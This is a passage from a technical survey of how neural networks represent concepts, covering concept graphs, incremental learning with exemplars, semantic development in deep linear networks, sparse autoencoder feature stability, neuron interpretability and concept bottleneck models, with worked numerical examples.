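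Chang recommends that a network learn mainly basic-level concepts, such as dog, and leave broader ones to the graph. Wang and colleagues find the basic level by multiplying P(e | c) by P(c | e). The second factor is how often c is the concept named when e is mentioned as an example of something. The concept "item" scores low on the first factor because it has many other examples, and a very narrow concept scores low on the second because people rarely mention it. The results are uneven. For "penguin", the top concept is "flightless bird", although Rosch's experiments would suggest "bird", and the third is "colorful criminal", presumably because of the villain in the Batman comics.

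The graph also leaves much of the labelling undone. Probase classes robin and chicken as instances, but by the definitions used here they are kinds of bird. The graph does contain individuals that people write about, such as China, but not the particular cardinal in somebody's photograph. The core public data set contains only "is a" relations, so it doesn't supply the attributes. Typicality comes from counting words, so it doesn't show which of a network's features belong to "bird".

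Chang also uses the term "sub-concept" in two senses. In Chang's definition of a concept, sub-concepts are components, as wings are of a bird. The description of Microsoft's graph instead uses Probase's meaning, a narrower kind such as songbird. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two relations, and count a statement that one thing is part of another as evidence against an "is a" link. A designer who looked up the sub-concepts of "bird" in the graph to label components would therefore find songbirds and seabirds instead of wings and beaks.

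The blog of ConceptNet, a rival database, reported that Microsoft had shut the graph down, and Netzschleuder links to an archived copy of the download page. CODL doesn't depend on Microsoft's graph, since Chang allows for any comparable one.

### One structure read in two directions

Chang remarks that concept representations and "concept-oriented feature representations" are two views of the same thing. The grouping is a list of pairs, each linking a feature to the concept, instance or attribute it belongs to. Sorting the list by feature gives the bottom-up view, which shows what feature 17, for example, belongs to. Sorting it by concept gives the top-down view, which shows all the features of "bird". The two views are equivalent because they contain the same pairs.

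This equivalence applies only to the finished list, and data-driven and concept-driven training differ in how they produce it. Someone could train DINOv3 in the usual way, name its features afterwards and end up with a list of the same form. But some features might match no chosen concept, and some concepts might have no feature. Concept-driven training would prevent these mismatches, but it might discard useful information that no specified concept covers. How much the two methods differ in practice depends on how closely the features from ordinary training already match human concepts.

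### Learning from exemplars

Labelling features at four levels would take a lot of work, so Chang suggests training on a few typical instances of each concept, called exemplars. A program can make more of them by rotating, shifting, rescaling or recolouring the pictures. The idea comes from Exemplar-CNN, a method that takes random patches of images, makes many altered copies of each, and trains a network to recognise which patch a copy came from. The network learns features that stay the same under the alterations. Chang would replace the random patches with typical instances of concepts.

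The choice of alterations matters more than Chang acknowledges. If the program recolours the pictures, training pushes the network to give a red cardinal and a blue copy of it the same features, which discourages it from representing colour. This suits the concept level but works against the attribute level, where colour is one of the attributes the features should record.

New concepts keep arriving, and a network that has learned cardinals and jays and then trains only on owls will lose much of its ability to recognise the first two. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Chang's remedy is the method of Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, which keeps a limited number of old images as exemplars. When new classes arrive, the program first records the scores that the existing network gives for every old class on each training image. It then trains the network on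 all the new images together with the stored exemplars. One part of the loss rewards correct labels for the new classes. Another part, called distillation, keeps the scores for the old classes near their recorded values. If the old network gave an image a score of 0.7 for "cardinal" and the new one gives g, this part equals

−(0.7 log g + 0.3 log(1 − g))

which has its minimum of 0.61 at g = 0.7 and rises to 1.19 at g = 0.2.

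After training, the program chooses exemplars for each new class. It computes the average feature vector of all the class's images, then adds exemplars one at a time, each time choosing the image that brings the average of the chosen images closest to the overall average. Suppose there is room for two exemplars, and a class has four images with the features (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 4), which average to (2, 1). This example omits the real method's scaling of every vector to length 1 and doesn't let the program pick an image twice.

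| Image | Distance from (2, 1) | Distance of its average with (2, 0) from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | already chosen |
| (4, 0) | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| (2, 4) | 3 | 1 |

The program picks (2, 0) and then (2, 4). Their average, (2, 2), becomes the prototype of the class. A new image goes to the class with the nearest prototype. If its features are (4, 3), it is 2.24 from this prototype and 4.12 from another class's prototype at (8, 2), so it is assigned to the first class.

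Chang defines exemplars as typical instances, but (2, 4) is the least typical of the four by distance from the average. The program chose it because it balances the first pick. The method stores exemplars but compares new images only with their average, as in prototype theory, so it is less of an exemplar theory than its vocabulary suggests. It works this way because the program can recompute the prototypes from the stored images as training changes the features, whereas the weights of an ordinary output layer would become outdated.

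Rebuffi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with room for 2,000 exemplars. This allows 200 exemplars per class after ten classes and 20 per class after all 100. To make room for new classes, the program drops the most recently chosen exemplars from each existing class. The table gives the percentage accuracy over all classes learned so far, averaged over the whole sequence, when classes arrive 2, 10 or 50 at a time.

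| Method | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 57.0 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| iCaRL without distillation | 57.6 | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| iCaRL with an ordinary output layer in place of prototypes | 36.6 | 59.3 | 68.2 |
| Stored images in training, without distillation or prototypes | 57.0 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| Distillation without stored images | 11.7 | 44.4 | 64.5 |

The stored images matter most when classes arrive in small batches. With two classes at a time, training on stored images with no other protection against forgetting did as well as the full method, while distillation without stored images nearly failed. A network with no protection assigned every image to a class from the latest batch. The selection procedure also worked well. With ten classes at a time, computing prototypes from all the training images, which limited storage would rule out, raised accuracy only from 64.1% to 64.5%.

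These results support CODL less than the shared vocabulary suggests. iCaRL trains on all the available images of a class when the class first appears, and uses exemplars only to help it remember the class later, so the experiment doesn't show that a few exemplars are enough to learn a concept. Its features come from an ordinary convolutional network trained without instance or attribute labels, so the method shows how to add concepts over time whether or not the features are grouped.

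iCaRL was also an early method. Chang (2022), in *Exemplar-Based Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, turns to newer ones for classes with only a few examples. One of them, ERDIL, links exemplars in a graph and penalises changes in the angles between the links. If training doubles all the distances between exemplars, the angles stay the same, so the network can rearrange its features to some extent without losing the relations between classes.

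### Generative and contrastive versions

In *Generative Concept Representations*, also from 2018, Chang proposes to represent concepts by probability distributions. One tool for this is the variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture x into a distribution q(z|x) over hidden variables z, and its decoder tries to rebuild the picture from values drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

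E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the picture well. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from p(z), a simple standard distribution from which the decoder can later generate new pictures. Chang lists three advantages of such a model over ordinary features: it can express uncertainty, combine more easily with probabilistic reasoning, and learn from unlabelled data. But none of these advantages ties a hidden variable to a named concept. Chang acknowledges that in this kind of model "the training algorithm is free to invent the 'concepts' it needs", and that the variables are usually hard to interpret. CODL was meant to solve that problem.

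The papers of 2021 and 2022 turn to contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of similar pictures together and pushes others apart. For a picture with the vector z, a similar picture z⁺ and dissimilar ones z⁻, a common loss, which Chang reproduces, is

−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between degrees of similarity. With τ = 0.5 and a single dissimilar picture, the loss is 0.18 if z·z⁺ is 0.9 and z·z⁻ is 0.1, and 1.78 if the two values are swapped.

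In the standard method, z and z⁺ come from two altered copies of one photograph. A later method, NNCLR, replaces z with its nearest neighbour among the stored vectors of other photographs, so training can bring the vectors of two different cardinals together. For labelled pictures, Chang also excludes neighbours with a different label and includes other pictures with the same label. This should produce tight clusters for each concept, but it also removes the differences between individual cardinals that the instance level needs. Chang says the focus here is on concrete concepts and uses "concept" and "class" interchangeably. Of the four levels proposed in 2018, these papers work out a training method only for the concept level.

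The role of labels changes too. In the 2021 paper, Chang states that labels serve only to identify the learned features and connect them to the graph, and are not training targets. This is close to data-driven learning with names added afterwards, although the designer still chooses the exemplars.

### Two levels, and language models

The same paper introduces a model with two levels. The embodied level contains features that come from a particular sense, such as sight, and the symbolic level contains the concept graph. For concrete concepts the two levels are connected, so the features of dogs link to the node "dog". An abstract concept such as justice may have little at the embodied level. Chang bases the model on brain research, which found that people blind from birth and sighted people both represent knowledge about how things look in part of the anterior temporal lobe, and that sighted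 people also represent it in the visual cortex. These findings make the model plausible as an account of people, but they don't show that a network would work better with two levels.

*Dual Embodied-Symbolic Concept Representations for Deep Learning* (Chang, 2022) develops the model and turns the graph itself into vectors. A method called TransE learns vectors such that "cardinal" plus "is a" comes close to "bird". The match can only be approximate, because if "cardinal" plus "is a" and "jay" plus "is a" both equalled "bird" exactly, cardinal and jay would have the same vector. Chang objects that such methods consider each fact in the graph separately, and the paper goes on to methods that also use a concept's neighbours.

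The supporting results in this paper all come from other researchers. One system uses word vectors to help a network learn new classes of images from a few examples without forgetting the old ones. Another matches images and captions more accurately by adding concepts that often occur together, such as bed and bedroom. GB-Net is the closest to the original plan. It builds a graph of the things in a picture and links each of them to a concept in a graph of general knowledge. In the photograph of the two birds, the node for the bird on the left would link to "bird". This connects instances to concepts, but it links whole nodes, each with its own vector, and doesn't label the features inside the vector.

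By 2023 language models had become the main tool. Chang (2023), in *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning with Large Language Models*, calls them "excellent, though implicit" systems for learning concept representations. The word "implicit" is a large concession, because a language model learns from text in the data-driven way. In 2018 Chang had written that deep learning could not do anything requiring reasoning, but the 2023 paper cites a study in which GPT-4 beat specially trained models on some reasoning tasks. Other studies it cites found that the models of the time were only moderately consistent about how concepts are related and understood abstract concepts less well than concrete ones.

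The paper's only original demonstration is a set of conversations with chatbots about the sentence "People drink Java at the Java conference in Java". Google's Bard correctly explained that the three uses of the word meant the coffee, the programming language and the island. Its list of concepts left out the island and the people, so Chang prompted it to add them and then asked for a concept graph. The graph had a single node for Java, with links to all three meanings and another link showing that people drink it. Like the list "red, blue, cardinal, jay", the graph contained the right concepts but didn't record which belonged together, so it didn't show that the Java people drink is the coffee.

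## What networks learn about categories without being told

Some networks learn to separate animals from plants without being given either category, and there is an exact account of how this happens in one simple kind of network. Chang's proposal, however, assumes that ordinary training leaves a network's knowledge of concepts unorganised.

### How a network finds animals and plants

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. With two layers, the output is ŷ = W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same outputs but would learn them differently. The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the target y lists its properties. Training changes the weights to reduce the squared difference between ŷ and y.

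This table, adapted from their example, has four items and seven properties.

| | Canary | Salmon | Rose | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, recovers the distinction between animals and plants even though the table has no row for "animal" or "plant". It splits the table into modes, each pairing a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties. A mode's singular value s measures how much of the table that mode accounts for.

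The modes come from counting the properties that each pair of items shares. Every item has 3 properties, the two animals share 2, the two plants share 2, and an animal and a plant share only 1. The canary's row of counts is (3, 2, 1, 1). A pattern belongs to a mode if multiplying it by the grid of counts only rescales it, and the scaling factor is s². For the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the canary's row gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, it gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates the canary from the salmon, it gives 3 − 2 = 1. The pattern that separates the rose from the oak also has a scaling factor of 1.

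Saxe and colleagues show that a two-layer network starting from very small weights learns a mode in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the tiny strength each mode has at the start. The last column below uses ε = 0.01. Rescaling the inputs would change these times but not their order.

| Pattern | What it separates | s² | s | Learning time, in units of τ |
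|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing; it holds what all four share | 7 | 2.65 | 2.1 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | animals from plants | 3 | 1.73 | 3.0 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | canary from salmon | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | rose from oak | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |

The network therefore learns animal versus plant before canary versus salmon. This order depends on having two layers. The change in each layer's weights is proportional to the other layer's weights, so a mode grows faster as it gets larger, and the network learns strong modes sooner. In a one-layer network, the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), which gives 5.6, 5.2 and 4.6 for the three sizes of mode, so the network learns all of them at about the same time.

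Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. The next table gives the two-layer network's output for "flies" as it completes each mode.

| Learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Rose | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals from plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Canary from salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each stage, the network outputs the average for the smallest group it can tell apart. Partway through training, its output for salmon is halfway between flying and not flying, although no example showed a flying salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. A one-layer network never makes this mistake, because the positive and negative contributions grow together and cancel throughout training.

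When training ends, the canary's vector in the middle layer is 1.41 from the salmon's and 1.65 from the rose's, so the layer reflects the categories. But the theory determines these vectors only up to a rotation, so the direction that separates animals from plants could lie along one neuron or be spread over all of them without changing the outputs.

The same mathematics defines an item's typicality as its position along a direction that separates categories, such as birds from fish. This position is a weighted sum of the item's properties, each weighted by how strongly it goes with the distinction. If most birds in the data fly, a penguin ends up closer to the middle than a sparrow. The prototype is an average of all the items, weighted by their typicality. Both the categories and the property weights come from the data, whereas older definitions needed someone to decide in advance which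 items were birds or which properties mattered.

Some categories are too faint for the network to learn. Suppose each of K_f properties occurs with probability p in each of K_o members of a category and with a lower probability q elsewhere, among N_o items and N_f properties in all. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

and show that the network learns nothing of the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network picks it up, although most members lack most of its properties. With 30 of each, coherence drops to 0.71 and the category is lost in the noise.

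The theory agrees less well with Rosch's basic level. In an ordinary hierarchy the broadest distinctions always have the largest singular values, so "animal" should have the advantage over "bird". Saxe and colleagues get an advantage for "bird" only by assuming that categories at that level are especially unlike one another.

People also made the network's task easier by choosing the seven properties and filling in the table, whereas a network trained on photographs has to extract properties such as "has petals" from pixels. The mathematics also assumes that the inputs don't already resemble each other in useful ways. An earlier simulation suggests that the result doesn't depend on linearity, since a nonlinear network trained on plants and animals separated the two kingdoms first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. Evidence about models that learn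 from ordinary text and pictures has to come from studying those models.

### Hierarchies in language models

Two studies from 2025 compared large models with people. Du and colleagues found that multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, represent objects along human-like dimensions. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues found that language models broadly agree with people about which things belong to the same category, but agree only weakly about which members are typical. The weak agreement may come from the training text, since writers mention chickens far more often than robins for reasons that have little to do with which bird is more typical.

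Text also contains information about which concepts are above others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain how a model could pick it up by learning only which words occur near each other. For words i and j, they compare the probability P_ij of finding both in a short stretch of text with the probability expected by chance, P_i P_j:

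M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

If "owl" and "bird" occur together three times as often as chance predicts, their M value is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The vectors of word2vec, an early method for representing words, come from the strongest patterns in the table of M values for word pairs.

Nava and Wyart found that M falls with the number of "is a" links between two words in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their fitted curve for one family of words is M = 1.967 e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links, so each extra link lowers M by about 71%. In a hierarchy where organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish, the curve gives a strength of 2.71 for the pattern that separates the plant branch from the animal branch, and 1.80 for each of the patterns that separate bird from fish and flower from tree. Broad distinctions are stronger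 than fine ones, as in the table of the canary and the oak, but here they come only from counts of neighbouring words.

To test this on real vectors, they sampled fifteen-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each word at the top. The main patterns in word2vec's vectors matched the predicted ones much better than when the words were shuffled. The same was true of the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to score each possible next word.

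These results change the interpretation of earlier work by Park and colleagues, who had proposed that the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular refinement. For example, if animal is (2, 0), then bird could be (2, 1) and fish (2, −1). Moving from bird to fish changes the second number and leaves the first, which stands for being an animal, at 2. The test is whether bird minus animal is perpendicular to animal, and Gemma's vectors come close to passing it. Park and colleagues attributed the pattern to its usefulness, since it lets a model change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. But Nava and Wyart built vectors from their curve alone, with no language model, and these came about as close to passing. So although Gemma's geometry is good evidence that its vectors contain the hierarchy, it is little evidence that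 the model has special machinery for handling "is a".

Their study covers single words outside any sentence, and leaves out words that have more than one of the chosen meanings. A separate question is whether a direction keeps its meaning while a model is running. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single direction that makes a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. It also reports pairs of directions that each produce one behaviour but together produce an unrelated third. Hewitt found these directions by optimising for the effect, so they show what a model can be made to do, but are weaker evidence about directions that a model learns in training and uses itself. Hewitt rejects that distinction unless someone can define a "natural" direction, but accepts that some directions may still behave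 in the simple way the hypothesis describes. So a neat arrangement of vectors for the hierarchy of animals doesn't guarantee that the model uses them as the arrangement suggests.

### Why a sparse autoencoder gives a flat list

Nava and Wyart knew which categories to look for. Sparse autoencoders are for cases where nobody has such a list, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the general form. The autoencoder takes an activation vector h from a trained network and computes

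z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

z has many more entries than h, and nearly all of them are zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so the second formula rebuilds h by adding up a few of these directions, weighted by the entries of z. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z), where R is a penalty that grows with the activity in z. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

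The result is a flat list because neither formula relates one entry to another. Shuffling the entries of z and the columns of W_dec in the same way would leave the reconstruction and the loss unchanged. An entry's place in the list therefore carries no information, and an entry for cardinals has no link to an entry for birds. If several entries are active, the list doesn't record whether they describe one bird or two.

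Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that the features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one entry for birds, while a larger one has separate entries for cardinals, jays and owls, which researchers call feature splitting. Both dictionaries can be accurate, but someone who wants to know the network's concept of a bird gets a different answer from each.

A related fault, absorption, follows from the preference for few active entries. Suppose a network represents any bird by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the bird is a cardinal, so that a cardinal is (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions rebuilds the cardinal with both entries at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A dictionary with a combined entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it with that entry alone, at a strength of 1.41. The penalty favours the combined entry, so the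 entry for birds stays inactive on cardinals. A reader of the list would conclude that the network doesn't class cardinals as birds, although its activation still contains the direction for birds at full strength. Absorption is most likely where concepts are nested, and those are the concepts a concept graph would need to link.

Random starting weights also affect which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn substantially different features. To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the seventh layer of GPT-2, an older language model, with the same data in the same order. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). About 52% of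 the features recurred in at least 91 of the others, and about 10% recurred in no more than four. Longer training reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

Removing some of the stable features damages the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable features also look more like concepts. Automatic descriptions mention substrings for 11.3% of stable features and 38.9% of unstable ones, while the word "phrase" appears for 32.0% of stable features and 4.1% of unstable ones. So about half of the list is reproducible, and that half contains most of the features one would want to attach to a concept graph.

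Together, the unstable features cover much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides that region differently. Similarly, any two perpendicular axes describe the points on a flat surface equally well. To test whether this could produce the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of those directions in a single plane. The autoencoders almost always recovered the other 80, but a direction found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. For an attribute that takes several dimensions, such as colour, the whole region may therefore be a better unit than any single feature.

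Some researchers have tried to build more order into the dictionary. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary under several limits on the number of active entries, so the few strongest entries must give a rough reconstruction on their own. This table compares it with other designs on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, and a perfect score is 1.

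| Design | Average active entries | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Original design with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The hierarchical version is much more stable and only slightly less accurate, but its hierarchy is based on importance for the reconstruction. Another method puts the entries in a fixed order and trains progressively longer stretches from the start of the list to reconstruct the activations. This also makes the features more consistent, but the order doesn't record which entries are kinds of others.

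As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The stable features nearly disappeared, but the automatic descriptions could still score well. A convincing automatic description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

### What single neurons contain

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023 a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how easy they were to interpret, and the median score was 0. A project at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, now finds that 90% of neurons have one main function, as mentioned earlier, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

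Better tools and better models both contribute to the change. Cammarata also suggests that some neurons seem to mix meanings because they grow offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

How broad a category a neuron responds to also varies with the size of the network. Cammarata retrained versions of the image network Inception across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting in autoencoders, except that it happens in the network itself. It suggests that ordinary training groups similar things at a level of detail that depends on the network's size. Nobody chooses that level,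 so it may not match the basic level or any node in a concept graph.

Networks often group things by association. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The Titanic is a ship, while a steam engine is a part of some ships, but the neuron's activation varies only in strength and doesn't record which relation holds.

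Tigges and colleagues tested how much weak activations matter in a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of neurons and simulated the neurons' activity from those descriptions. Substituting the simulated activity for a neuron they had switched off repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is a much stronger test than predicting whether a neuron will fire, because the description has to capture something the model uses.

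The reply by inneratom-ai qualifies the finding about weak activations. The original test left untouched one expert that is always on in this model, and counting its neurons raises the share that the model keeps from about 8% to about 18%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models get larger, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a single clear meaning, a reader would face about 286,000 separate entries for one token, so clean features don't remove the need for grouping and may increase it in large models.

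*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that neurons explain the representations of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, less completely and less clearly than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that old designs produced messy neurons, but it also shows that training does not always produce clean ones.

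Researchers may disagree about superposition partly because they have studied different parts of the network. A transformer has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to, and separate neurons inside the layers. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to share space in the stream, which has more to hold, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, while the encouraging results of 2026 concern neurons inside the layers, so both sets of findings can be right.

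### Are these human concepts?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the network processes instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a neuron represents airplanes only if it is active for airplanes and the network gets worse at recognising them without it. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

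Freiesleben finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. Features that transfer to new tasks must capture something more general than coincidences in the training data. But an image classifier can mistake a panda for a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see, so it must rely partly on patterns that people don't use. Some of those patterns are reliable. For example, a sweater's texture may predict the label "sweater" very well, even though people go by other cues.

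The evidence for concepts in single units looked weaker still. Network dissection scores how much a unit's active region overlaps with an outlined concept. In the original work, the best examples had an overlap of about 30%, and 4% was enough to give a unit its label. One network had up to 37 units labelled "airplane". Removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that units often match a concept only loosely and don't perform its function in the network.

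The 2026 experiments answer part of this criticism because they switch neurons off and measure the effect. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. But they report that corrupting a fact usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these stand for ideas connected with the fact, so people can still read the fact from them, though no single neuron carries it. Freiesleben asked for a network in which removing individual units destroys a concept's role. This evidence points instead to concepts spread over groups of readable neurons.

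Even a readable neuron may stand for something narrower than a concept. The neuron that adds "John" to the output for both a password cracker and an evangelist has one clear function, but the two Johns share only a name. In the terms used earlier, the neuron has an extension of sorts, the occasions on which "John" is the next word, but no interesting intension. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, objects more broadly that human concepts are hierarchical and combine systematically into new ones, while nothing in a language model's design requires the same of its features. Hierarchy can still appear without being required, and Nava and Wyart found a fair amount of it.

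### Which complaint about ungrouped features survives

The criticism that features mix unrelated meanings now applies much less to neurons in recent models, though it is still disputed for older networks and the residual stream. Features still come without labels. Adding labels afterwards has become much easier, but someone has to check each one by intervening on the network, because the descriptions of an untrained GPT-2 also sounded plausible.

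Ordinary training still doesn't supply an explicit record of which features belong together and how. A network's vectors can reflect categories, placing canaries near salmon and both apart from oaks, but nearness is a single quantity, and a concept graph needs several kinds of link. Writers presumably mention wings near the word "bird" because they are part of a bird, and cardinals because they are a kind of bird, but a count of neighbouring words treats the two alike. A well-ordered space of categories also doesn't show which of two birds in a photograph is red. Networks develop some means of keeping individuals apart without supervision, and language models hold a good deal of information about attributes, but in both cases someone has to look for the structure afterwards.

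Shani concludes that designers should build concepts into language models from the start, which is close to what Chang proposed in 2018. Shani also concedes that making concepts explicit doesn't ensure that they combine properly, and that no shared benchmark compares designed concepts with those researchers find after training. Since networks already learn to partly organise categories without concept-driven training, its supporters have to show that specifying the concepts and links in advance gives something better.

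## Tying features to named concepts

The simplest way to specify concepts in advance is a concept bottleneck, a layer with one unit for each concept on a list. The network makes its prediction from these units alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and most later systems that tie features to names build on it.

### From a picture to scores to an answer

A bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns a picture into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as "red" or "has a crest". The second, f, turns the scores into an answer, usually through a weighted sum. Every training picture therefore needs labels for the concepts as well as for the class. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, give the loss for training both parts together. For one picture x with class y and k concepts, it is

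CE(f(g(x)), y) + (λ/k) Σⱼ CE(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual negative-logarithm loss. The first term is the prediction loss, which is low when the answer is right. The second is the concept loss, which is low when the scores ĉ match the concept labels c. The number λ sets the weight of the concept loss.

Suppose a network has to tell cardinals from blue jays using three concepts, and it receives a photograph of a cardinal in bluish evening light.

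| | Red | Blue | Crest | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from g | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Weight for cardinal | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Weight for blue jay | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |

The sums give a probability of 0.18 for cardinal and 0.82 for blue jay, so the network gets the bird wrong. The prediction loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.70, and the concept loss is the average of −ln 0.3, −ln 0.4 and −ln 0.9, or 0.74.

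A person who sees that the bird in the photograph is red can set the "red" score to 1. The sums become 2.7 for cardinal and 0.7 for blue jay, and the answer changes to cardinal with a probability of 0.88, without any retraining. But "blue" stays at 0.6, because the basic design treats each concept separately. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that learns how the concepts depend on one another. Debole's team instead treats colour as a single choice between exclusive values, so raising "red" to 1 lowers "blue" to 0. In the example, this raises the probability of cardinal above 0.99. It also gives the network something close to an attribute, since red and blue are now values of colour.

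Designers can also train the two parts separately. If f is trained on the true concept labels, its training doesn't include the mistakes g makes. Training both parts together can cause leakage, where the prediction loss pushes extra information into the scores.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds, and showed that people can correct its concepts. Debole and colleagues later described its accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary networks, while Gao and colleagues said that accuracy often suffers because the bottleneck discards information that no listed concept covers. Both can be true, since how much accuracy is lost depends on which concepts are listed. For example, a list containing only "crest" could never separate cardinals from blue jays, because both have crests.

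The weighted sum also cannot express a rule such as "white or brown but not both". *Learning Through Concepts* (Vemuri, 2026) gives the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is white or brown depending on conditions. For each colour to count as evidence, both need positive weights, but then an animal with white and brown patches gets the highest total. Vemuri replaces the sum with adjustable logic gates, which can learn the rule and which people can still read. On photographs of birds, one learned rule for the ringed kingfisher links black upper parts to a spotted wing pattern.

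### A vector for each concept

Hybrid models, as Gao's survey calls them, try to recover lost accuracy by letting some information bypass the bottleneck. The predictor receives both the concept scores and a set of unnamed features, and training discourages the unnamed features from repeating what the concepts already express. The risk is that the predictor relies mostly on the unnamed features.

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, keep the named concepts but represent each with a vector instead of a single number. A score of 0.9 for "red" doesn't record whether a bird is scarlet or rust-coloured, while a vector can also encode the shade. For each picture, the network computes one vector for the concept's presence and another for its absence, then mixes them, weighted by the probability that the concept is present. If the two vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 0) and the probability is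 0.3, the mixture is (−0.1, 0.3). A person can still correct the concept by setting its probability to 1, which replaces the mixture with (2, 1).

This comes closer than the original bottleneck to Chang's idea of a group of features that belongs to a concept. However, only the probability has a label to match, so the rest of the vector can hold anything that helps the prediction, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

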